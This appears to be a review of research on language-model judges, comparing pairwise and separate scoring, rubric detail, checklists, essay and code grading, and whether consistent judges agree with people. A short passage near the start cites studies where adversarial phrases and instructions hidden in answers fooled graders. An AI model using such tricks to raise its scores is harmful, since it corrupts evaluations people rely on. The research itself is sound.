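Judges usually identified the better answer in both pairwise comparisons and separate scoring when one answer broke a formatting requirement. When the faulty answer was made more assertive, pairwise judging became much less accurate, but the accuracy of separate scoring barely changed. Pombal and colleagues similarly found that judges favour their own outputs more in pairwise comparisons.

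Scoring answers separately isn't safer against every kind of manipulation. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, cites one study in which pairwise judging better resisted adversarial phrases, which are short strings that raise a judge's score for any text that contains them. In another study it cites, instructions hidden in an answer fooled rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attacks on average.

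### Separating the format from the criteria

JudgmentBench changed the format and the criteria at the same time. Its preference judges saw two outputs without criteria, while its rubric judges saw one output with criteria.

Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026), in *CriterAlign*, come close to separating the two. They used one judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, on 3,785 pairs of computer programs with human preferences. The judge could also see evidence such as screenshots of the running program, and it had to predict whether people preferred A, preferred B or called a tie. The criteria came from RRD, the method that splits coarse criteria into finer ones:

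| | No criteria | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One program at a time | not tested | 55.0% |
| Two programs together | 60.4% | 61.8% |

Criteria lowered accuracy when the judge applied them to one program at a time and raised it slightly when the judge compared the two programs on each criterion. The gain of 1.4 points over a direct preference is close to what chance could produce. The 55.0% comes from a weighted sum of the verdicts, while the 61.8% comes from a final call in which the judge weighs the verdicts itself. The choice between the two formats had a larger effect. When both ended with a final call of this kind, comparing the programs on each criterion was at least 8.5 points more accurate than checking them one at a time.

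The full CriterAlign method adds written guidance about what people value in code, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 derived from a separate set of human choices. The guidance helped with or without criteria:

| | No guidance | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference | 60.4% | 64.4% |
| Comparison on each criterion | 62.2% | 66.3% |

Guidance added about 4 points and criteria added about 2. A second dataset, on web development, shows a similar pattern without guidance. Accuracy was 65.0% with a direct preference, 61.1% with criteria applied to one output at a time, and 68.0% with criteria applied to both outputs together.

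When a judge compares two outputs on each criterion, its verdicts also have the weaknesses of comparison. The judge favoured the first program in 44.4% of criterion verdicts and the second in 31.5%, although people preferred the first and second programs about equally often. Li and colleagues therefore repeat each comparison in the opposite order and discard the verdicts that change. In one example, the criterion was whether users could adjust a program's settings while it was running. Neither program allowed this, but the judge still awarded the criterion to one of them.

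Judging one output at a time still leaves some order effects. Xu and colleagues found that when a judge scores several criteria in one call, the order of the criteria shifts the scores.

### Why criteria helped in RubricBench

On RubricBench, judges were 25 to 46 points more accurate when they used human-written criteria than when they gave a direct preference, which seems to contradict JudgmentBench. Three differences between the experiments probably explain most of the apparent contradiction.

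The judges on RubricBench saw both answers with or without a rubric, so Zhang and colleagues changed only the criteria. In JudgmentBench, only the lawyers without a rubric saw the answers side by side, so the two groups differed in both the criteria and how they viewed the answers.

Length also worked in opposite directions. RubricBench favours pairs with a longer or better-looking rejected answer, and two of the judges without a rubric did worse than guessing despite instructions to ignore length. In JudgmentBench, the longer output was nearly always the intended winner. The team's estimates of $Q$ and $L$ give a rough idea of how much this matters. If the better output is the longer one in a share $\lambda$ of pairs, the win rate of preferences would be

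$$0.5 + 0.070 + 0.133\,(2\lambda - 1)$$

This gives 70% when the better output is always longer and 44% when it is always shorter. If length has no effect on rubric scores, preferences would fall below the rubrics' 54.2% once $\lambda$ dropped below about 40%. That assumption may not hold for the lawyers' scores.

Length can't account for the whole gain on RubricBench, where accuracy with human criteria reached 73% to 85%. The third difference is how well the criteria fit the pairs. RubricBench's annotators wrote the few requirements that an answer must meet, and many of its pairs differ on one of these requirements, such as refusing a harmful request. The legal outputs came from one model answering the same prompt and differed mostly in degree. Criteria about what an answer must contain probably help more when the answers differ on a requirement than when they differ in degree.

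### Comparing two outputs criterion by criterion

A judge can use a rubric while comparing answers directly. *SoK* cites a study of US law exams in which a pairwise judge given the rubric did as well as one that scored each answer separately. But the review found no tests, on legal answers, of pairwise judges that give a reason for each criterion.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, developed a general method of this kind. It relies on a "meta-rubric", which is written guidance on how to choose criteria, how to weight them and which failures are unacceptable. For each pair of answers, an ordinary language model works through these steps:

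1. It lists the important differences between the two answers.
2. It uses the meta-rubric to turn those differences into criteria with weights.
3. It compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (the first answer is much better).

A program then takes the weighted average of these verdicts. For the two pasta answers, suppose naming the right cause has weight 3 and keeping to the length limit has weight 1. Answer A gets +2 for the cause and −1 for its extra sentence, so it wins with a score of (6 − 1)/4 = 1.25. Unlike a yes/no checklist, these verdicts record how large the difference is on each criterion. The system runs every comparison in both orders and treats contradictory results as a tie. If a program can check a requirement, such as a word limit, the system can add that result separately.

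Jia and colleagues improved the meta-rubric by automatic search. A model proposed changes, and the system kept the versions that best predicted about 2,000 human preferences from outside the test sets. The table shows the final system's accuracy in per cent, with Qwen3-235B as the judge. PPE is a set of human preferences, and the figures are for its Chinese part:

| Method | RewardBench 2 | PPE | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
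|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| Without listing differences first | 88.9 | 80.6 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 87.5 |
| Scoring one answer at a time | 86.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 86.1 |
| Criteria from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 | – | – | – |
| Meta-rubric before the search | 85.4 | 74.6 | – | – | – |

The best conventional reward model in the comparison averaged 84.3%. Pairwise comparison worked better than separate scoring when both used criteria. But the results don't include the same judge choosing directly without criteria, so they don't show how much the criteria contribute.

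The fourth row complicates even that conclusion, because this version apparently still compared the two answers, but on criteria written before the model had seen them, and did no better than scoring one answer at a time. Much of the benefit may therefore come from fitting the criteria to the pair. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a model doing this may, as in CDRRM, choose criteria to suit a preference it has already formed.

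They also used the system as the reward for training a language model. Scores on five benchmarks averaged 68.4 when training used a conventional reward model, 69.4 when it used the same principles to score one answer at a time, and 71.3 when it used the full pairwise system. Over 70% of the full system's total gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, and the EQ-Bench score fell by a point.

Comparing every pair of answers would have taken too much compute during training, so the system picks one answer at random from each group and compares the others with it. Judging still took 45% of the training time.

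## Which tasks gain from finer criteria

Human-written criteria made judges far more accurate on RubricBench, while lawyers did better at ranking legal work without a rubric. These experiments differed in too many ways to show whether the type of task explains the different results. Better evidence comes from studies that give the same judge the same outputs and change only the level of detail. Some of these studies have the judge check smaller pieces of text, while others give it more specific criteria or longer descriptions of the same criteria.

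### Checking an answer against a reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four ways of checking a factual answer. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and chose one of three labels: supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Each method took one call:

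- **Split the answer:** the judge lists the claims in the candidate answer and looks for each one in the reference.
- **Holistic:** the judge considers correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and style bias without splitting anything.
- **Split the reference:** the judge lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the answer covers each one.
- **Split both:** the judge makes both lists.

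The questions came from three datasets, 200 from each. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions that need several answers, and QAMPARI has questions with a list as the answer. One candidate for each question was an exact copy of the reference. The other was a misconception on TruthfulQA and half of the right answer on ASQA and QAMPARI. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

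| Dataset and judge | Split the answer | Holistic | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 90.0 |
| ASQA, GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 80.3 |
| ASQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 75.5 |
| QAMPARI, Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| QAMPARI, GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| QAMPARI, Gemini Flash Lite | 95.3 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
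| TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA, Gemini Flash Lite | 96.3 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |

On ASQA, splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than the holistic prompt, and splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate. Nearly all the difference came from the incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 labelled 16% of them as incomplete when it split the answer, 46.5% with the holistic prompt and 87% when it split the reference.

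One ASQA question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives two dates, 28 July 1923 for the start of work on the bridge and 26 October 1928 for the start of work on its arch. The candidate answer gives only the first. When Opus 4.6 split the candidate answer into claims, it found one claim, confirmed it and marked the answer as supported. When it split the reference instead, it had two claims to check and found that the candidate answer was missing one.

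The two methods measure different quantities. If $A$ is the set of claims in the answer and $R$ the set in the reference, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}$$

The bridge answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Splitting the answer into claims measures precision, which stays at 1 however much a truthful answer leaves out. Splitting the reference measures recall and turns each of its claims into a requirement, like a checklist for that one question.

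In their survey, Chen and colleagues instead attribute the weak result from splitting the answer to fine-grained decomposition, which they suggest can fragment a judge's reasoning about completeness. But splitting the reference is just as fine-grained, and judges found the most omissions that way.

Zhang tested some other explanations on 50 ASQA candidates. When the judge split the answer, telling it to assess completeness as well as accuracy did not help. Opus 4.6 stayed at 78%, while three versions of the holistic prompt scored 88% to 94%. Changing the output length limit also made little difference.

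In another test, the judge followed the holistic instructions but had to report its findings in the claim lists from the first method. Opus 4.6 scored 80%, compared with 78% when it split the answer and 88% with the normal holistic prompt. The normal holistic output has a field for unsupported or missing points, but the claim lists have no place for missing ones. Giving the judge somewhere to record omissions may therefore matter as much as whether it splits the answer.

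On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers contradict the reference, splitting the answer into claims did as well as the holistic prompt or better. The advantage was significant for Gemini Flash Lite and for Sonnet 4.6, which judged only with these two methods, but not for Opus 4.6 or GPT-4.1. In one case, the reference answer was that the side of the road to drive on depends on the country, and the candidate answer was to drive on the right. Opus 4.6 rated the candidate partially supported with the holistic prompt, but unsupported when it split either the reference or the candidate answer. Zhang hypothesizes that going through the claims one by one helps a judge notice contradictions.

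Splitting the reference used 28 to 29% more tokens than the holistic prompt on ASQA and 63 to 69% more on QAMPARI. On QAMPARI, splitting brought almost no gain because the holistic prompt was already right over 99% of the time.

### Whether an omission counts as an error

The ASQA labels are strict. An answer that gives the right date for the bridge would satisfy many people, but the dataset's construction makes it incomplete. Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all of them incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang accepted as supported. One gave the date on which the states ratified the 13th Amendment, which answered the question, but the reference also covered the amendment's passage.

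The order of the methods then reversed. These are the numbers of correct verdicts out of 60:

| Judge | Labels | Split the answer | Holistic | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus 4.6 | By hand | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | By hand | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | By hand | 55 | 53 | 52 |

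One person supplied the hand labels, possibly after seeing the judges' verdicts, and splitting the answer beat the holistic prompt by only one or two verdicts. The reversal is also partly a result of the scoring rule, because a method that catches omissions must lose points when omissions stop counting as errors. A developer therefore has to decide whether omissions are errors before choosing what the judge should split.

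Freely written answers raise the same problem. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote 100 new answers to ASQA questions, and Zhang labelled the answers as supported without checking that they were complete. Judges that split the reference accepted only 19 to 36% of them. Some of these answers probably left out something important, but a reference often contains details that the question didn't ask for.

### Checklists for general instructions

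For general instructions there is often no reference answer to split into criteria, so the judge needs a checklist written from the prompt. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, asked whether every output needs one. They had eight judges assess each item ten times without a checklist, and added one only where the ten verdicts disagreed enough. If seven verdicts favour one answer and three the other, the disagreement is 3, and a threshold of 3 or lower triggers the checklist. When the judges gave scores, disagreement was the standard deviation of the ten scores.

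GPT-4o wrote the checklists by six methods. The first was a basic prompt for yes/no questions, and the second and third asked for half as many questions and one and a half times as many. The fourth told GPT-4o to consider possible answers, which produces questions such as whether the response gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 metres. In the fifth, GPT-4o criticised and revised its own checklist, and the sixth used TICK's prompt without its examples. The judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for current judges.

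In pairwise comparison, selective use of checklists made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and method, compared with about two expected by chance at the usual 5% level. Six of the eight judges were least accurate with no checklist. When the judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. For half of the judges, agreement with people was lowest with the basic checklist, lower even than with no checklist.

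No single method of writing checklists worked best in every case. For comparing pairs of responses, checklists written by considering possible answers worked best with GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B, while those written with TICK's prompt worked best with Llama 3.1 8B and both Mistral models. For scoring single responses, self-revised checklists worked best with three judges.

The human labels may explain much of the contrast between pairs and single scores. The pairs came from LLMBar, where annotators agree more than 90% of the time. Some of those pairs were written to mislead judges, which gives a checklist more errors to correct. The single scores came from InFoBench, where expert raters' scores correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. Such disagreement limits how closely any judge can match people, as in Huynh and colleagues' tests. InFoBench also supplied only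 250 answers, compared with 885 pairs from LLMBar. Furuhashi and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

### Essays scored as a whole or by trait

Several studies have found that judges agree with teachers more closely on an essay's overall score than on separate traits such as grammar. Huynh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either format. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compares the two formats on a much larger scale, with nearly 40,000 essays and five open models. Among its datasets, ASAP 2.0 has a single overall score for each essay, ELLIPSE has scores for six traits, and DREsS has scores for three.

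Each judge scored every essay with two prompts. The short one gave only the names of the traits and the scale (or just the scale for an overall score), and the long one added the full rubric with a description of each level. The table shows agreement with the human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa:

| Judge | ASAP 2.0, short | Long | ELLIPSE, short | Long | DREsS, short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
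| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Agreement was highest on overall scores, but the datasets have different writers, raters and scales, and no essay received both overall and trait scores. The difference therefore doesn't show that scoring by trait is harder. The comparison between shorter and full descriptions is more reliable because it used the same essays and judges. For all five judges, full descriptions raised agreement on overall scores and lowered it on DREsS. Results on ELLIPSE were mixed, with a clear drop only for Llama 3.1 70B.

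Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another, making a judge less consistent and too strict. Their figures for Llama 3.1 70B make it possible to separate these two effects. If $r$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$ are their standard deviations, and $d$ is the average difference between them, then

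$$\kappa_w = \frac{2r\,\sigma_m\sigma_h}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_h^2+d^2}$$

Uniform strictness lowers kappa through $d^2$ but leaves $r$ unchanged. For cohesion on ELLIPSE, kappa fell from 0.57 with the short prompt to 0.41 with the long one, while the judge's scores went from 0.12 to 0.55 points below the human scores. Solving the formula for the correlation $r$ gives 0.58 for the short prompt and 0.59 for the long one. The longer descriptions made the judge stricter but no worse at telling which essays were more cohesive.

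The same holds for the other scores. The implied correlation, averaged over traits, falls from 0.62 to 0.61 on ASAP 2.0 and from 0.51 to 0.50 on ELLIPSE, and stays at 0.47 on DREsS. These values are approximate because the published figures are rounded and average over two parts of each dataset. They suggest that full descriptions mostly changed how strict this judge was, which helped on ASAP 2.0, where it had been too harsh, and hurt where it became even harsher.

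That kind of error is easy to correct. Kucia and colleagues recommend having people score a small sample of essays and adjusting the judge's scores by the average difference between the two sets of scores. The adjustment matters most for grammar, where Llama 3.1 70B gave scores about one point lower than the human raters did on a five-point scale.

### Rubrics for student code

A rubric for a program can name general qualities, such as correctness, or the steps that solve a particular problem. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of rubric on student code in Java. One dataset had 150 solutions to 25 algorithm problems from a practice website. The other had 80 submissions from a university exam in object-oriented programming, in which students filled in seven functions of a program their teachers had laid out.

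One algorithm problem asks whether two words are anagrams. Its rubric describes three valid solutions and gives marks for each step. For example, a student can count the letters of the first word, subtract those of the second and check that every count is zero. A student can also sort both words and compare them.

In the main comparison, several models graded each program and the system combined their scores, mostly by majority vote. The table shows the correlation with the human marks:

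| Rubric | Algorithm problems | Object-oriented exam |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.562 | 0.904 |
| Specific to the question | 0.825 | 0.900 |

The specific rubric helped a great deal on the algorithm problems and made no difference on the exam. Chen and colleagues cite the study as showing that specific rubrics far outperform general ones on code, but this is true only of the algorithm problems.

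Pathak and colleagues think the contrast arises from the model solution, which every grader received. The exam submissions closely resembled it, so graders could compare the two directly. The model solution was less useful for algorithm problems, where a correct program may take an entirely different approach. They did not test this explanation by removing the model solution. The choice of exam submissions may also have mattered, because the team took 20 from each of four mark ranges, and programs of such different quality are easy to rank with any rubric.

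The gain on algorithms may be somewhat inflated. The human graders used the same specific rubrics, so a judge with the general rubric was compared against marks based on rubrics it had not been given. The specific version also had an extra step, in which GPT-4o identified the student's approach before grading.

On the exam, the judge's correlation was 0.912 when it received the whole detailed rubric in one call, but 0.742 when it received one step per call. With single steps, it also gave about 11.5 fewer marks out of 35 than the human graders, even though it was prompted to be liberal. Pathak and colleagues found that it tended to give no marks for a step unless the code fully met it. In RuVerBench, by contrast, separate calls were much more accurate for judging coding agents' records. The exam programs were short, so the judge had little to search through, and a step such as "return the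 complete list of players" may be easier to interpret next to the steps before it.

### Whether detail helps reasoning and hurts coding

According to Chen and colleagues, detailed rubrics help on reasoning tasks but hurt on coding tasks when they introduce irrelevant criteria. The claim comes from a narrower study, *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025), in which models graded another judge's verdicts to find out which ones to trust, rather than grading reasoning or code.

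GPT-4o mini first chose between the answers in 350 JudgeBench pairs and was right 61.7% of the time. Other models then rated each of its verdicts from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including accuracy, logical soundness, fairness and relevance to context. The system kept only verdicts with a weighted average above 4.5. The short rubric described each criterion briefly, and the long one used three sentences for the description and two to explain the scoring. The table shows the percentage of kept verdicts that were right:

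| Model rating the verdicts | Reasoning, short | Reasoning, long | Coding, short | Coding, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5 | 65.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.5 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.6 | 54.2 | 61.1 | 60.5 |

The long rubric helped three of the four models on reasoning, though one of the gains was negligible. On coding, it clearly lowered the percentage of correct verdicts for two models. But there were only 42 coding pairs, and GPT-4o's two percentages come from 18 correct verdicts out of 31 and 12 out of 23. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

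Li, Mohamud and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fairness and relevance to context don't suit programming and therefore mislead the model. This can't explain the difference between the two seven-criterion rubrics, because both contain the same criteria. It might explain why GPT-4o mini did better on coding with a one-sentence rubric, at 66.7%, than with either of those, but nobody tested this by removing the criteria thought to be irrelevant.

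*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught more of the written chains of reasoning that had led to wrong answers when it had a detailed rubric built for the domain. This was true in software engineering, mathematics and chemical engineering. Balanced accuracy also rose in all three, though usually by less than the share of wrong chains caught. However, the judge used two stages with the rubric and a single prompt without it, so the extra stage may account for some of the gain.

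When evaluating AI agents that do research, giving the judge less text at a time may be safer than adding criteria. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges detected failures more accurately when they assessed single steps or parts of a report than when they assessed the whole. This held across models and with or without a rubric. Adding rubric dimensions had a less consistent effect when judges assessed the agent's process, which requires them to follow evidence across many steps. The paper argues that the additional scores can add noise for judges that struggle with long texts.

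### Effects and explanations by task

The explanation for ASQA has the most direct experimental support, although the experiments used only 50 candidates. The explanation for essays is based on a calculation from one judge's published scores. The other explanations are conjectures that fit the results.

| Task | What became finer | Effect | Likely reason | Status of the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
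| Factual answers, omissions count (ASQA) | Claims in the answer | 7 to 16 points less accurate | No list of what is missing | Partly tested |
| Factual answers, omissions count (ASQA) | Claims in the reference | 13 to 21 points more accurate | Each claim becomes a requirement | Partly tested |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Claims in the answer | As accurate or slightly better | Contradictions are easier to notice | Conjecture |
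| General instructions, pairs | Checklists for uncertain cases | Significant difference in 20 of 48 cases | Some pairs are built to mislead judges | Conjecture |
| General instructions, single scores | Checklists for uncertain cases | No significant difference | Human raters disagree | Conjecture |
| Essays, overall score | Descriptions of each level | Higher agreement for all five judges | Strictness closer to that of human raters | Calculated for one judge |
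| Essays, several traits | Descriptions of each level | Lower agreement on DREsS, mixed on ELLIPSE | Judge becomes too strict | Calculated for one judge |
| Algorithm problems | Steps for the specific question | Correlation up from 0.56 to 0.83 | Correct solutions vary widely | Conjecture |
| Object-oriented exam | Steps for the specific question | No change | Submissions resemble the model solution | Conjecture |
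| Verdicts on reasoning questions | Longer descriptions | Small gains for most models | More guidance on a complex task | Conjecture |
| Verdicts on coding questions | Longer descriptions | Clear drop for two of four models, few cases | Irrelevant criteria | Doubtful, since both rubrics had them |
| Work of research agents | Shorter pieces of text | Better detection of failures | Less text to search at once | Conjecture |

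## Whether finer criteria make judges consistent, and whether consistent judges are right

Finer criteria leave a judge less to interpret, so they might make its verdicts more consistent even where they don't make them more accurate. CheckEval's yes/no questions made verdicts on news summaries more consistent. But several experiments from 2025 and 2026 showed that judges can agree with themselves and with one another without agreeing with people.

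### How two judges can agree and both be wrong

A judge can be called "consistent" if it repeats its own verdicts, agrees with other judges, or agrees with people. Of these, only agreement with people measures accuracy.

Suppose two judges check ten answers to the pasta question against the criterion "names lower air pressure as the cause". Both make the same mistake, which is to give credit to answers that mention only the lower boiling temperature:

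| What the answer says | Answers | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the air pressure | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Mentions only the boiling temperature | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Mentions neither | 2 | no | no | no |

The two judges agree on all ten answers, so their kappa is 1. Each agrees with people on only seven, which gives a kappa of 0.4. Running the judges again or adding a third judge with the same bias would not reveal their shared mistake.

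Disagreement is more informative, because when two judges give different yes/no verdicts, one of them must be wrong. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the judges' error rates, $d$ is the share of items on which they disagree and $b$ is the share on which both are wrong, then

$$e_1 + e_2 = d + 2b$$

If two judges disagree on 20% of items, at least one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Judges that never disagree could still have any error rate, because they could both be wrong on the same items.

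### Repeatable judges that differ from people

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured all three kinds of agreement using two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, as judges. Each judge scored 300 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. The rubric listed criteria such as correctness and clarity and described five score ranges, but the judges returned only an overall score for each answer. Nine people scored the same answers.

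| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with people | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

The more repeatable judge was further from the human scores. The two judges' scores also correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than with the human scores.

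Disagreement among the human raters can't explain this, because their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. Agreement that high suggests the differences in quality were easy to see, which makes the judges' weak results more surprising. But both judges are old, and all the answers came from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than current chatbots. The study also had no condition without a rubric, so it doesn't show whether the rubric made the judges' scores more repeatable.

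### Criteria that change between comparisons

A preference judge has no written criteria, so it may apply different ones to different pairs of answers to the same question. It might prefer one refund email for its politeness, then reject an equally polite one for its length. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call this situational preference. Their test suite, Sage, checks for such inconsistencies without human labels.

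Sage has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. Sage then calculates two measures:

- **Local inconsistency:** the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places.
- **Global inconsistency:** the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

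Judges were much less consistent when the answers were similar in quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 models, changed its verdict on 7.2% of pairs when the answers came from six models of varying strength, and on 25.0% when they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Feng and colleagues tested whether shifting criteria were responsible by having a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. On the similar answers, local inconsistency fell by 16.1% and global inconsistency by 11.0%. If these are relative reductions, as the wording suggests, a judge that changed its verdict on 40% of pairs would still do so on about 34%.

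The experiment partly supports the idea that a judge's criteria drift. Most of the inconsistency remained when the judge used the same rubric for every pair. The improvement might also come from using any written criteria, rather than the same ones each time, so a judge that wrote a new rubric for each pair would have been a better control. Global inconsistency doesn't prove drift, since a judge's preferences can be circular even if its criteria never change.

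Feng and colleagues argue that consistency is a good proxy for accuracy. Across the 13 models, local inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2. But stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so this correlation doesn't show that making a particular judge more consistent will make it more accurate. A judge that always picked the longer answer would score zero on both of Sage's measures, meaning perfect consistency, however often it was wrong.

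On the same test, twenty graduate students gave conflicting verdicts on 33.2% of the pairs of similar answers. But different students judged the two orders of each pair, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between people, while the models' figures compare each judge with itself.

### Rewriting the criteria on which judges disagree

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous. *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026) tested whether a developer can use such disagreements to repair a rubric without human labels. The panel had five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The procedure was as follows:

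1. A model splits each rubric into narrow clauses.
2. The five judges apply every clause to a fifth of the data.
3. For each quality, such as coherence, the system selects the clauses on which the judges disagree most, up to half of the clauses and no more than five.
4. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrites each selected clause after reading the disputed cases and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it receives examples that all five judges passed or failed.

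As a control, the same model rewrote an equal number of the other clauses in the same way. The table shows agreement on the remaining data. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the five judges, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement with people compares the judges' combined verdict with human ratings, using a different measure for each dataset:

| Dataset | Agreement measured | Original rubric | Disputed clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
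|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Among judges (alpha) | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 |
| SummEval | With people (Kendall's tau) | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | Among judges (alpha) | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 |
| HealthBench | With people (macro F1) | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Topical-Chat | Among judges (alpha) | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 |
| Topical-Chat | With people (Spearman) | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

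On SummEval, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). The control edits had almost no effect, so it mattered which clauses the model rewrote. But the judges' agreement with people did not measurably change. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed significantly. HealthBench was a weak test, because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

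The likely explanation is that disagreement between judges shows where a criterion is ambiguous but not which reading people had in mind. In the airline example, one judge might read "Is it short?" as "under 100 words" and another as "without needless sentences". Rewriting the criterion as "under 100 words" would make the judges agree, but if people meant "without needless sentences", both judges would then be wrong about some emails.

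The formula above shows how the two effects can cancel out. Suppose two judges disagree on 20% of items and are both wrong on another 5%, so their average error rate is 15%. A rewrite then removes every disagreement. If the judges now agree on the right answer for half of the disputed items and the wrong answer for the other half, their average error rate is still 15%.

The rewrite made two judges more repeatable on SummEval and one less repeatable. The share of repeated scores that differed fell from 24.6% to 21.4% for GPT-6 Luna and from 10.2% to 5.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but rose from 8.6% to 11.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

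In a preliminary check, two judges from different companies made the same mistake. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked it as met for an answer made up entirely of questions. Haiku correctly explained that the answer failed the criterion, but gave the opposite verdict. A search for disagreements would not have flagged this case if the other judges had made the same mistake.

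### Dropping disputed criteria instead

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use the same kind of disagreement to delete criteria. For each criterion, the system counts the outputs on which all the judges agree, $n_{\text{agree}}$, out of $n$ outputs in total. It then estimates how reliably judges can apply the criterion:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n}$$

The added 1 and 2 keep a criterion with very few outputs from getting an extreme score. If the judges agree on 40 of 45 outputs, the estimate is 41/47, or 0.87. If they agree on 30, it is 0.66. At the strictest threshold, 0.80, the system keeps only the criterion that scores 0.87. The system needs at least three judges because agreement between two gives no independent check of a criterion's reliability.

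On the legal tasks from JudgmentBench, filtering the criteria raised kappa between the judges' majority verdicts and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Filtering affects the average differently from the method in *Agreement Without Alignment*, so the two results may be compatible even though they seem to contradict each other.

Rewriting keeps every criterion and is meant to change the verdicts, whereas filtering only changes which verdicts are counted. Suppose judges match people on 95% of verdicts for six clear criteria and 65% for four disputed ones, an average of 83%. Deleting the disputed criteria raises the average to 95% without improving any verdict.

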